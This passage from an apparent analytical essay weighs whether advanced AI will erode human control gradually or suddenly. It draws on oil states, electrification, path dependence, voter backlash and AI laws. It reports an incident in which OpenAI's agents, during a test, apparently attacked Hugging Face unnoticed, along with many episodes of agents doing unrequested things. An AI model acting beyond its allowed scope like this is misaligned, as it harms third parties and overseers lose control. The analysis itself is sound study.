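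About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for one of the three problems, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of all conversations. In most of the worrying conversations, users asked for a verdict or a script and accepted what they got.

A second sample, of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, suggests that the problem was growing. The increase was sharpest around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released new models. Sharma and colleagues do not know the cause. The mix of users who gave ratings may have changed, or people may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more favourably than average, and companies use such ratings to train models.

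The study covers only one company's product. It treats each conversation separately, so it cannot follow a person over months. The larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the team included people with an interest in each side of the argument.

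The study also measures something narrower than the gradual-loss hypothesis describes. Sharma and colleagues don't count the loss of a skill as disempowerment unless people need it to understand the world or act on their values. In their view, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation has lost nothing. By this standard, a caseworker who can no longer decide a claim unaided might not count as disempowered, although she has lost effective control. The study is good evidence that some people willingly hand personal judgements to a machine, but it does not show that governments or employers need people less.

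### Is AI income like oil income?

Oil deposits can't move, so a government that controls the land can take the profits. AI income goes first to private companies, most of them in a few countries. If Andersen and Ross are right that oil became harmful only when governments captured the money, AI income might not make most governments independent of their people. Many could lose the taxes they now collect on wages without being able to tax the foreign companies whose AI replaced the workers. Those governments would be weak and short of money, which would harm their citizens in a different way.

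Von Knebel discusses a related argument by the political scientist Carles Boix. Rich people who can move their wealth abroad have less reason to fear democracy, because voters cannot tax them heavily without driving the money away. Owners of oil fields cannot move them, so they have more reason to prefer an authoritarian government. AI falls somewhere in between, because data centres and power stations are hard to move, but a company can copy a model or shift its profits to another country fairly easily.

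The record of oil states may understate the danger from AI. Oil money can pay soldiers and officials but cannot replace them, and the shah lost power partly because his army would not go on fighting for him. Kulveit and colleagues worry about AI that brings in money and also does the work of the police, the army and the civil service, which no oil state has had. Because states depend on soldiers and officials, an AI state would have to automate far more than its factories before it was as independent of its people as the theory requires.

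### Do rights disappear when the reasons for them do?

Voters in rich democracies kept their rights after conscription ended and states no longer needed mass armies, which suggests that people need not lose political influence when the state stops depending on them. Retired people also do little paid work and cost governments a great deal, yet politicians are careful not to offend them because they vote in large numbers. However, their position depends partly on the support of younger workers, who have parents and expect to grow old themselves. If nobody's work were needed, there would be no workers to provide that support.

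The history of Black voters in the American South is more worrying. In 1870 a constitutional amendment banned states from denying anyone the vote because of race. But between 1890 and 1908 southern states kept most Black men from voting through poll taxes, literacy tests and other rules that did not mention race. The number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. The amendment stayed in the Constitution, but Congress did not enforce it effectively until 1965.

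This case complicates every simple version of the dependence argument. Southern landowners took the vote away from Black people while still depending on their labour, so being needed as workers did not protect them. The Republican Party had once relied on Black voters in the South, but it stopped defending them once it could win national elections without them. The case is also a clear example of a formal right surviving for decades after most of its holders had lost the use of it, though automation played no part.

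Kuwait shows how insecure rights can be when a ruler has little need for the people who hold them. The country first elected a parliament in 1963, after it became rich from oil, which the simplest version of the rentier theory would not predict. The parliament has sometimes forced ministers out, but emirs suspended it in 1976 and 1986, and again in May 2024 for up to four years.

### Would voters act first?

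People who see their influence declining could vote for parties that promise to tax AI, spread its ownership or reserve certain decisions for humans. In the toy example they would have a long time to do this, because the government keeps making concessions until the share of revenue from their work has fallen from 60 to 24 per cent. Jedlička's complaint that gradual accounts leave out organised resistance is partly justified here, since *Gradual Disempowerment* says more about why people would give way than about how they might resist.

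Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why resistance might fail. First, in relative disempowerment, incomes and public services may improve for years, so voters would have to give up visible benefits to prevent a loss they hadn't yet felt. Sharma and colleagues' finding about ratings is consistent with this, although how someone rates a conversation about a boyfriend is weak evidence of how they would vote. Second, a country that limits AI may fall behind economically and militarily if other countries don't. Kulveit and colleagues quote a study of states under such pressure, which found that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

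Competition does not always prevent protective laws. Britain limited factory hours even though mill owners warned about foreign rivals, and other industrial countries later passed similar laws. But British workers kept their bargaining power during the decades Parliament took to send inspectors into the mills, because the owners still needed their labor. Voters who waited that long to respond to AI might have less bargaining power by the time they acted. Democracies that begin to decline also seldom recover in time. In research that von Knebel cites, only about one in five avoided a complete breakdown once autocratic change had begun.

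## The case that existing institutions will persist

The faster AI spreads through the economy, the less time voters have to act. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect its transformative effects to take decades. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, is the best-known recent argument for something close to the persistence hypothesis. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. A normal technology can still be important, since they call electricity and the internet normal too.

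### From the laboratory to the workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three processes that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when people and organisations use the products and change how they work. For example, a company might build a legal research tool on a new model within months, but law firms then have to learn when to trust it and how to bill for work that takes a tenth of the time, and courts have to decide what to do about citations the tool invented. Jotwell's review of the essay uses this kind of example.

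Adoption should be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of the essay's examples is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its maker's own tests, but an independent study in 2021 found that it missed two-thirds of cases. The example shows why hospitals should adopt such models slowly, but it is weaker evidence that they do, because hundreds of American hospitals were already using this one when the study came out.

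Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control partly because a growing share of jobs will consist of controlling AI. Those jobs could give people effective control or only nominal control. A caseworker who has four minutes to approve each AI-drafted decision holds such a job, but may not have time to check the decision properly.

They have since refined the argument. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) explains that most of the limits lie outside the technology, so better AI would not remove them. American air traffic control, for instance, still relies on equipment from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are well known. They also accept that the whole thesis might be wrong, which they consider more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves (recursive self-improvement). In a July 2026 keynote, *What will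 be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity of this kind, but he doubted that any laboratory result would suddenly put everyone out of work. A test by his and Kapoor's team, listed in *At a glance*, gives the thesis some support. AI agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on them rejected both results. Two cases are limited evidence, and the models keep improving.

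A larger revision concerns misuse. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted the slow timetable for jobs but not for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that their argument about misuse had always been a different one. A criminal doesn't have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator, so slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from him. Safety then depends on defenders improving as fast as attackers, which requires governments to get better at ordinary policymaking. Narayanan and Kapoor think the US federal government is currently too rigid to do this well, so they want to reform the institutions they defend.

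Their claim most open to challenge, from the 2025 guide, is that controlling AI doesn't "even seem particularly hard". From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that the attackers were probably its own agents, which it had been running through a cybersecurity test. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, OpenAI had paused training twice by late September, and AI companies and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which agents had done things nobody asked for. The pauses show that OpenAI could still stop its systems, but for about a week it had formal control over agents whose actions it did not know about.

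### How factories changed from steam to electricity

People who argue that adoption is slow usually cite the American factory. In the 1880s a typical large factory had one steam engine, which turned long iron shafts under the ceiling. Leather belts ran from the shafts to each machine. If a shaft broke, every machine on it stopped. Machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them, even if this didn't match the order of the work, and owners built factories with several storeys to keep the shafts short.

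The first central power stations opened around 1882. At first, factory owners who bought electric motors mostly replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved a little fuel. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. The large gains came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then build light single-storey factories, place the machines in the order of production and repair one without stopping the others.

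| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving US factory machinery |
|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% |
| 1909 | About 25% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | About 80% |

The first figure comes from a 1990 study by the economic historian Paul David, summarised in *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. The others are rounded from historians' estimates. David found that electricity took about forty years to reach the halfway point. The growth of electric motor capacity accounted for about half of the jump in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s.

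Factory owners had good reasons to delay switching from steam to electricity. A working steam plant was already paid for, and the best use of motors required a new building. If factories last forty years and owners electrify only when they rebuild, one in forty converts each year and half still run on steam after twenty years, even if every owner knows that electricity is better. Steam itself had spread slowly. The IMF (2025) cites Nicholas Crafts's finding that it raised productivity noticeably only after 1830, half a century after James Watt's main improvements. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson see a similar puzzle today, as impressive technologies are widespread but have not shown up in the productivity figures.

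Electrification is strong evidence about how fast technology spreads, but much weaker evidence about how it affects control. Electric motors gave managers closer control over the layout and pace of work, and Ford started its moving assembly line in 1913, when most factory power still came from steam. So workers could lose control over their work well before the technology had finished spreading.

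Existing public institutions did adapt to electricity, but it took half a century and a financial disaster. In 1907 Wisconsin and New York set up commissions to regulate electricity companies' prices and service, and most other states followed. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main power company, had campaigned for state regulation since 1898, partly because he preferred it to cities owning the supply. His holding companies, which the state commissions could not supervise properly, collapsed in 1932, and Congress brought such companies under federal control in 1935.

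One of the main causes of the delay also doesn't apply to AI, because installing a chatbot doesn't require tearing down a building. The comparison therefore works only if changing job descriptions, contracts and laws is as hard as replacing buildings.

### Were past disruptions governable?

In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) compares AI with nuclear weapons for its risks, with the Industrial Revolution for its economic effects, and with fifty years of computing for its continuity. He argues that no past disruption was a true singularity because each "eventually became governable through new norms and institutions". He still thinks AI could be an exception in extreme cases.

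The nuclear comparison partly supports Makrehchi. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do, and treaties and inspections are part of the reason. But nuclear weapons are less governed than this suggests. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and near-accidents in nuclear command show that luck played some part in the outcome. Makrehchi himself points out that bombs need rare materials, while anyone can copy a released AI model. AI therefore lacks the scarcity of materials that made nuclear weapons containable.

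His industrial comparison has better evidence behind it, since Parliament did learn to regulate factories. But the disruption took decades to become governable, which would have been little comfort to someone who entered a mill in 1800. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12 per cent.

The claim is also hard to refute, because Makrehchi can count an episode as a success even if disorder lasts for eighty years before a new regime restores order. If new institutions had to replace the old ones, such an episode may support the abrupt-change hypothesis better than the persistence hypothesis.

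He proposes five tests of whether AI is still following the normal pattern. If it is, simple trends should keep predicting what AI can do, and systems should not improve themselves without human oversight. Audits and incident reports should reduce harm faster than new harm appears. Computing power, energy and data should remain limiting factors. Labour markets, schools and law should adapt within years instead of being overwhelmed within months. He sets no thresholds, so two people could apply the tests to the same year and disagree, but failed tests would still be evidence against the persistence hypothesis.

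### Why institutions last

The political scientist Paul Pierson's 2000 article, *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, gives the best-known explanation of path dependence in politics. Pierson uses an example from mathematics in which an urn starts with one red and one black ball. A person repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the red share rises from 50 to 67 per cent. Once the urn holds fifty balls of each colour, one more draw moves the share by only about half a percentage point. Early draws therefore affect the mix far more than later ones, and it settles at a level nobody could have predicted at the start.

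Institutions tend to persist when each year of use makes the next more attractive. Pierson, following the economist Brian Arthur, gives four reasons this happens. Setting up an institution takes a large investment, which people do not want to repeat. They learn to work within it. It becomes more useful as others join. And people plan around it because they expect it to last. Pierson thought politics was even harder to change than markets, because a bad government office has no competitor to replace it and politicians often write rules to be hard to repeal.

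All of this would help preserve human control at the imaginary benefits office in the first year. The caseworkers know the rules, the tribunal has its procedures, and claimants know where to appeal. By the tenth year, though, staff have trained on the software, other agencies' databases connect to it, and the people who could work without it have left. The British Post Office was still using Horizon in 2025, six years after losing in the High Court, because its planned replacement was late and far over budget. Path dependence helps to preserve human control only while human control is the established routine, and after that it helps just as much to preserve the automated system.

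### When the rules change and the powerful stay

In the model of reform described earlier, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson assumed that nobody could revoke the right to vote once it was granted. Their 2008 paper, *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, drops the idea that votes alone determine who has power, because an elite can also gain informal power by paying for lobbying, bribes or armed gangs. Elites are small, so each member gains enough from low wages to make contributing worthwhile, while a worker who gives up a week's pay to resist has almost no effect on the outcome.

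Suppose a group of landowners spends 10 a year on informal power and stops there because the next unit would cost slightly more than it would bring in. A reform then gives workers votes that are worth 5 units of power. This shrinks the landowners' advantage, which makes buying more power worthwhile again, so they raise their spending to 15 and restore the old advantage. Wages stay as low as before, and the landowners are poorer by 5. The result fails if the extra 5 costs more than cheap labour is worth to the landowners, or if someone stops them from spending it.

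Acemoglu and Robinson apply the model to the American South after the Civil War. Slavery ended in 1865, and some 2,000 Black men held public office while federal troops enforced the new rules. After the troops withdrew from the last state capitals in 1877, landowners and their allies regained control through violence, fraud, vagrancy laws and contracts that kept tenants in debt. The landowners had kept most of the land throughout. The historian Jonathan Wiener found that in five Alabama counties 43 per cent of the richest planters of 1860 were still in that group in 1870, hardly fewer than the 47 per cent who had done so over the previous decade. Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson showed in 2021 that slaveholders lost much of their wealth, but that by 1900 their sons had almost caught up with the sons of families who had been equally rich but had owned fewer slaves.

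This system ended as machines replaced its workers. Machines harvested less than a tenth of American cotton in 1950 and nearly all of it by 1970. The economic historians Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie argue that planters had opposed federal welfare programmes in order to keep their workers dependent on them, and lost interest in doing so once they needed fewer workers. In the model's terms, planters no longer gained enough from cheap labour to justify controlling it. Black southerners gained effective voting rights in 1965, just as machines were replacing many of them in the fields, which is the opposite of what the dependence argument predicts. The civil rights movement, the courts and migration to northern cities mattered at least as much as mechanisation, and many of those who could now vote had lost their livelihoods. Still, needing people's labour can give a ruler or an employer a reason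 to take their rights away.

The model counts against the hope that institutions will keep AI accountable. It explains how a new law can change nothing because the firms it targets have the resources to offset its effects.

### How fast are firms adopting AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the hundreds of millions of users AI companies boast of have access to a tool but don't necessarily use it for anything important. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on a given day. Narayanan's slide deck for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, reports that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that people used it in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. For the average worker, that is 12 to 84 minutes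 of a 40-hour week.

Such a limit can also vanish quickly, because some of what looks like slow human habit is a setting that one company can change for all its users. Use of the thinking models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and ChatGPT began to choose the model automatically. Nobody had to retrain or reorganise.

The US Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they use AI. Under its original question, which covered only the production of goods and services, the share rose from about 4 per cent in autumn 2023 to nearly 10 per cent two years later. The bureau then widened the question to any business function. With the new wording, the share rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis published in August 2026. If it kept rising at that pace, half of American firms would be using AI by about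 2031. AI is spreading faster than electricity did in factories, where it took some twenty years to go from under 5 to 50 per cent of power, though the two figures measure different things. The survey counts small and large firms equally, and a firm counts as a user even if only one employee drafts advertisements with a chatbot.

AI's abilities have grown much faster than firms' adoption of it. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, in hours of a skilled person's work. Amadori and colleagues cited its earlier finding that this length doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months, and several later estimates are nearer four. Over the same period, firms' adoption grew by a few percentage points a year. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this gap, and so far it counts in their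 favour.

Labour-market data also mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor. In May 2026 they could cite Thompson's observations that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent and employment was rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. But averages can hide early losses, and in August 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that although there was no widespread displacement, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

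One of Narayanan and Kapoor's firmer predictions faces stronger challenges. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *ai is not normal technology* (2026), a critique that accepts that jobs are changing slowly, disputes both parts of this prediction. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI had out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Giving to charity is not clearly against one's interests, so the prediction hasn't strictly failed, but it is closer to failing than Narayanan and Kapoor probably expected. This matters for the persistence hypothesis because elections are among the institutions that are supposed to absorb the other changes AI brings.

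### Old laws and new ones

Courts can apply laws written long before AI. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission until 2025, argues in *Slippery slop* (2026) that AI companies are already subject to the law on defective products, negligence and deceptive business practices. Several judges have allowed such cases to go ahead. States have also extended older statutes. Since January 2026 the Illinois Human Rights Act has covered employers whose use of AI discriminates against workers or applicants. This is layering in Mahoney and Thelen's sense, which the persistence hypothesis predicts.

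Khan is much less confident about the institutions themselves. She says that money in politics keeps even popular bills from passing Congress, that judges go easy on corporations, and that the current administration does not enforce the law against the wealthy. If she is right, the statutes are adequate but officials lack the will to enforce them, as was long true of Black voting rights in the South.

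New laws have come slowly, and legislators have softened or postponed several. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. Rules for high-risk uses were due to take effect the same day, including human oversight of systems that decide who gets public benefits. Six days earlier, an amending law postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The benefits offices most like the imaginary one therefore have sixteen more months before they must provide human oversight.

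New York's RAISE Act requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December after negotiating changes. The industry lobbied heavily, and the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. This looks rather like the influence of the landowners Acemoglu and Robinson describe, though the governor may also have wanted a law closer to California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. If the length of task AI can handle doubles every four months, it will have grown more than twentyfold between the legislature's vote and that date.

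Eighteen months is quick by historical standards, given that Parliament took 31 years to send inspectors into the mills. The persistence hypothesis requires law to keep up with how widely people use AI, which is growing slowly, rather than with what AI can do in a laboratory. But what AI can do matters almost immediately for misuse and for accidents during testing, and the law is plainly behind on both. Parekh cites a *New York Times* report from September 2026 that governments are mostly still debating and drafting.

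### Survivors and empty forms

Jedlička's warning about survivorship bias applies especially to lists of disruptions that societies overcame. Makrehchi includes the exchange of plants, animals and diseases that followed Columbus's voyage of 1492, and describes it as "absorbed within evolving state and market dynamics". European states and markets did absorb it, but the Aztec and Inca states were gone within about fifty years, and the population of central Mexico fell by perhaps 80 or 90 per cent in a century. The disruption seems governable only from the perspective of the societies that survived it.

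Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton avoided survivorship bias by counting failed constitutions as well as surviving ones. They studied national constitutions since 1789 and found that a typical one lasts only about 19 years. Britain and the United States, which supply most of the cases in this debate, are unusually stable. If AI takes several decades to transform the economy, a typical constitution would be replaced before the change was complete. But courts, tax offices and ministries often survive a change of constitution. France has had more than a dozen constitutions since its revolution, and its administration kept working through most of the changes. These findings weaken the general claim that institutions persist, but they are compatible with a narrower claim that offices doing routine work persist.

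The other objection is that an institution can survive without doing its job, as Rome's elected offices did under Augustus. A small modern test comes from New York City, where since July 2023 employers who use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have them independently audited for bias and publish the results. In 2024 researchers led by Lucas Wright checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18. Outsiders can't tell whether the rest broke the law, because some may not have used such tools, and employers can decide for themselves that their software doesn't influence decisions enough to count. The city's enforcement office reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, whereas state auditors who checked the same companies in 2025 found at least 17 possible violations.

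## The case for sudden change before or during automation

When laws change little in practice, as New York's hiring audits seem to, people who feel threatened by a technology may stop waiting for institutions and act for themselves. Petr Jedlička of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences expects something like this with AI, perhaps before it has replaced many workers. His August 2026 paper is the fullest recent statement of the abrupt-change hypothesis.

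### What gradual accounts leave out

Jedlička criticises Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues in particular. Both describe feedback between the economy, culture and the state, but he objects that they include only feedback that makes the danger worse. For example, job losses might weaken workers' bargaining power, which makes further job losses easier. He wants such accounts to include feedback that counteracts the danger too, such as job losses provoking strikes that slow automation. He thinks the omission comes from assuming that technology develops by its own logic while society adapts.

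The charge is only partly fair, since Jedlička acknowledges that Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider a revolution but assume AI-assisted security forces would hold it off. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether objecting would work than about whether people would object.

Jedlička adds several mechanisms that could redirect a gradual process. One is interpretation, since people act on what they believe is happening. If enough customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, whether the public blames AI for a company's lay-offs may matter more than whether AI caused them.

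Beliefs have political effects once people organise around them, and their opponents organise too. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose jobs or businesses depend on AI, facing "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it. He points out that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier victims of automation. His best example is Hollywood's screenwriters, who struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. But they won those limits in a union contract, so the case also supports the persistence hypothesis.

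Jedlička also includes path dependence, or lock-in, illustrated by railway gauges, the distance between the rails. He says that an Act of 1846 settled Britain's dispute over gauges, and that the Union's victory in the Civil War helped spread the same standard in the United States. Both changes took longer than this suggests. The Great Western Railway kept some of its wider track until 1892. Railways in the American South kept their wider track for 21 years after the war, then moved one rail inwards along about 11,500 miles of track in two days in 1886. Lock-in can therefore end suddenly when everyone agrees on a date.

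Countries will probably respond differently. Jedlička thinks the European Union's labour rules and social security might soften the effects of job losses, and that China's Communist Party can control both how companies deploy AI and what people hear about it. The United States leaves more to companies. He concludes that a single worldwide slide into disempowerment is unlikely. However, if only one country rebels against AI, companies may develop it in another.

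His last two mechanisms are psychological. People become attached to machines that respond to them. In one experiment he cites, children bonded within days with robots that could not speak but offered warmth and touch, and turned to them for comfort while their mothers were away. People also resist when they feel something is taking away a freedom they value, a response psychologists call reactance. A child raised partly by an AI system might grow up to defend such systems or to rebel against them.

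This list usefully corrects accounts in which nobody fights back, but it supports the case for sudden change less than Jedlička suggests. Lock-in and attachment would mostly help AI companies keep what they have gained, and only some of the other mechanisms would make revolt more likely.

### Technological and social singularity

Many writers use "singularity" for a moment when AI starts to improve itself so fast that society changes beyond recognition. Jedlička separates the technical event from the social one, because people might overturn their institutions while the machines are still limited. He calls the social event a "social singularity" only if the response is powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI. Protest, backlash or a delay in regulation is not enough.

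Anticipating the event could then prevent it. If enough voters believe that a superintelligent system is three years away and force their governments to ban the research, the system may never arrive, and historians will disagree about whether it was ever close. Jedlička also accepts that the technology may arrive despite the warnings.

Genetic engineering offers a small precedent whose outcome is known. In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Nobody had been hurt, but the biologists feared that new microbes might escape. Scientists largely complied, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss safeguards, and resumed most of the work under rules that the US government issued in 1976. That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier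 experiments at Harvard and MIT for about seven months, then allowed them under a local law. The federal rules changed how biologists worked without stopping the field, and the government relaxed them within a few years as the feared accidents didn't happen.

Anticipation thus redirected research modestly, through existing institutions. Restraining the biologists was also much easier than restraining AI companies would be, because the biologists were a small community that depended on public grants, and few had invested much money in the experiments they postponed.

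### Printing and the Reformation

Jedlička's main example of a technology that helped remake a whole society is the printing press, which he treats as a catalyst, following the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein. Printing let religious reformers spread attacks on the Church cheaply and in everyday languages, and he thinks it plausibly contributed to the wars that followed, including the Thirty Years' War.

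Good statistical evidence links printing to the Reformation. The economist Jared Rubin found in 2014 that towns with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Richer or more literate towns might have attracted both printers and Protestants, so Rubin used each town's distance from Mainz, where Johannes Gutenberg began printing, to predict which towns had a press. This method works only if distance from Mainz affected religion through printing alone, which is debatable because towns near Mainz lay in the Holy Roman Empire, where local princes could protect reformers from the emperor.

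The timing suggests that printing was not enough by itself to cause the Reformation. Gutenberg finished his Bible around 1455, and Martin Luther published his complaints about the Church in 1517. In between, the Church was one of the printers' best customers and ordered thousands of printed indulgences, the certificates that Luther later attacked. A successful revolt against the Church did not strictly require a press either. After a Church council had Jan Hus burned in 1415, his followers in Bohemia defeated several crusades and won religious concessions, all before Gutenberg's Bible. But their movement did not spread across Europe as Luther's did, and printing may explain some of that difference.

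The case is even weaker as evidence about automation. Presses took over the work of scribes, but displaced scribes did not lead the Reformation. Bishops and rulers who wanted to decide what others read lost control, while ordinary readers gained some. No one revolted in 1517 because they expected printing to cross some threshold. The example shows that a technology can make an old quarrel spread much faster, but it does not show a social singularity.

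### Why revolts surprise people

People might see little anger building up before a sudden break. A 1978 model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows why. In it, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in.

Imagine 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without encouragement. The person with threshold 1 sees this and joins in. That makes two rioters, enough for the person with threshold 2 to join, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

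If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks the window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two others, so the riot ends with one rioter. A reporter would describe a furious mob in the first square and a calm crowd with one vandal in the second. Yet the crowds differ only in one person's threshold, which raises the average from 49.5 to 49.51, a difference too small for an opinion poll to detect.

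The second crowd is also only one person away from a riot. If a stranger walks in and breaks another window, two people are acting, so both people with threshold 2 join them, and soon everyone does.

Granovetter found similar jumps in less contrived crowds. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds vary, is 12.0, about four people end up acting. If it is 12.3, nearly all of them do. The model assumes that everyone can see everyone else and that thresholds stay fixed, neither of which is true of a country. Still, it shows how a small cause can produce a large change, and why a small protest is poor evidence that a large one is impossible.

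The economist Timur Kuran added that people often hide what they want. Someone who hates the government may praise it in public because opposing it alone is dangerous. Each person then overestimates the government's support, and when a few people speak out, others discover that people share their view. In August 1978 the CIA judged that Iran was not even close to a revolution, and the shah fled five months later. In a 1990 poll of East Germans, 76 per cent said the previous year's peaceful revolution had taken them completely by surprise, and 5 per cent said they had expected it.

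Kuran's argument applies best where dissent is dangerous. A large hidden majority is less likely in a democracy, where people can criticise AI openly and pollsters often ask them about it. It is more plausible inside an AI company, where critics risk their jobs and shares.

### Does automation radicalise voters?

Voting for a radical party is safer than rioting, and researchers have studied its connection with automation in some detail. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen compared American local labour markets in the 2016 presidential election. Donald Trump did better where industry had adopted more robots, even after they accounted for import competition and other explanations. They estimated that he would have lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the election, if robot use had not grown in the preceding years. A small shift in votes would have been enough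 to change the result, because Trump won each of those states by less than 0.8 percentage points. He would have lost all three if about four voters in every thousand had switched from him to Hillary Clinton.

Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied individual voters in western Europe. Because people who take factory jobs may already differ politically from those who don't, they estimated each person's exposure to robots from the jobs that similar people in the same region had held before robots spread. More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right. Support for the radical left also rose with exposure, but significantly less.

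Voters may react before they lose anything, which would be a mild form of change by anticipation. In surveys that followed the same people over time in three rich democracies, Thomas Kurer found that a sense of falling behind others increased support for right-wing populists more than actual poverty did. But when Baobao Zhang convinced American workers in three experiments that automation threatened jobs, their views on welfare, immigration and trade stayed the same.

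Automation has often helped right-wing parties that offer less generous welfare, even where governments already compensate people who lose out, although workers who expect to lose their jobs would seem to have reason to vote for more. Jacobs examines this puzzle for AI in a survey of 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. About a quarter of workers valued their jobs mainly for the pay. They were the most pessimistic about AI's political effects, the most in favour of redistribution and the keenest to dismantle existing political institutions. But when workers expected AI to harm jobs in their own industry, pessimism about politics and the belief that the system is "rigged" rose most among those who valued work for its purpose, companionship or status.

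If that is right, paying people a basic income might not prevent a backlash. A fifth of the workers Jacobs surveyed would refuse to leave their jobs even for a guaranteed income of 120 per cent of their salary. But workers who thought AI was likely to replace them would accept less, by two to four percentage points of salary for each standard deviation increase in perceived threat. Feeling threatened may therefore make people both angrier and willing to leave work for less. These are associations in a single survey, supported by Google DeepMind, and general pessimism could explain both the anger and the lower demands. The survey also measured attitudes, and people who think politics is rigged may not vote for a radical party, let alone join a revolt.

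### The employees' letter

Events in 2026 provide a rough test of change by anticipation, because many people acted on what they expected AI to become. In late July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which they warned that AI that automates AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing such research. One early copy lists 1,171 signatories, and thezvi counted 1,224 soon afterwards in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

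The letter asks only for the means to slow down later, but some readers took it as a demand to slow down, as in the headline of Gold (2026), *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories disagreed even about slowing down later. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might well do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to reacting in panic.

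John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. This is an example of Kuran's mechanism in an unusually safe setting. An engineer who worried privately could now see that a thousand colleagues, some of them very senior, worried too. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that companies might have to pace development to give society time to adjust.

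Companies have thresholds too. According to the letter, each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. If five companies would each slow down once one other did, but none will go first, all five continue at full speed even though they would prefer to slow down. An agreement or a law could solve this problem, so the signatories wanted government help. Their request has drawn considerable support but has not yet led to such an agreement or law.

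A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed its agents' role in the attack on Hugging Face. Some employees may have signed because of that attack, and others because of what they expected AI might do in a few years.

### Pauses and an accord

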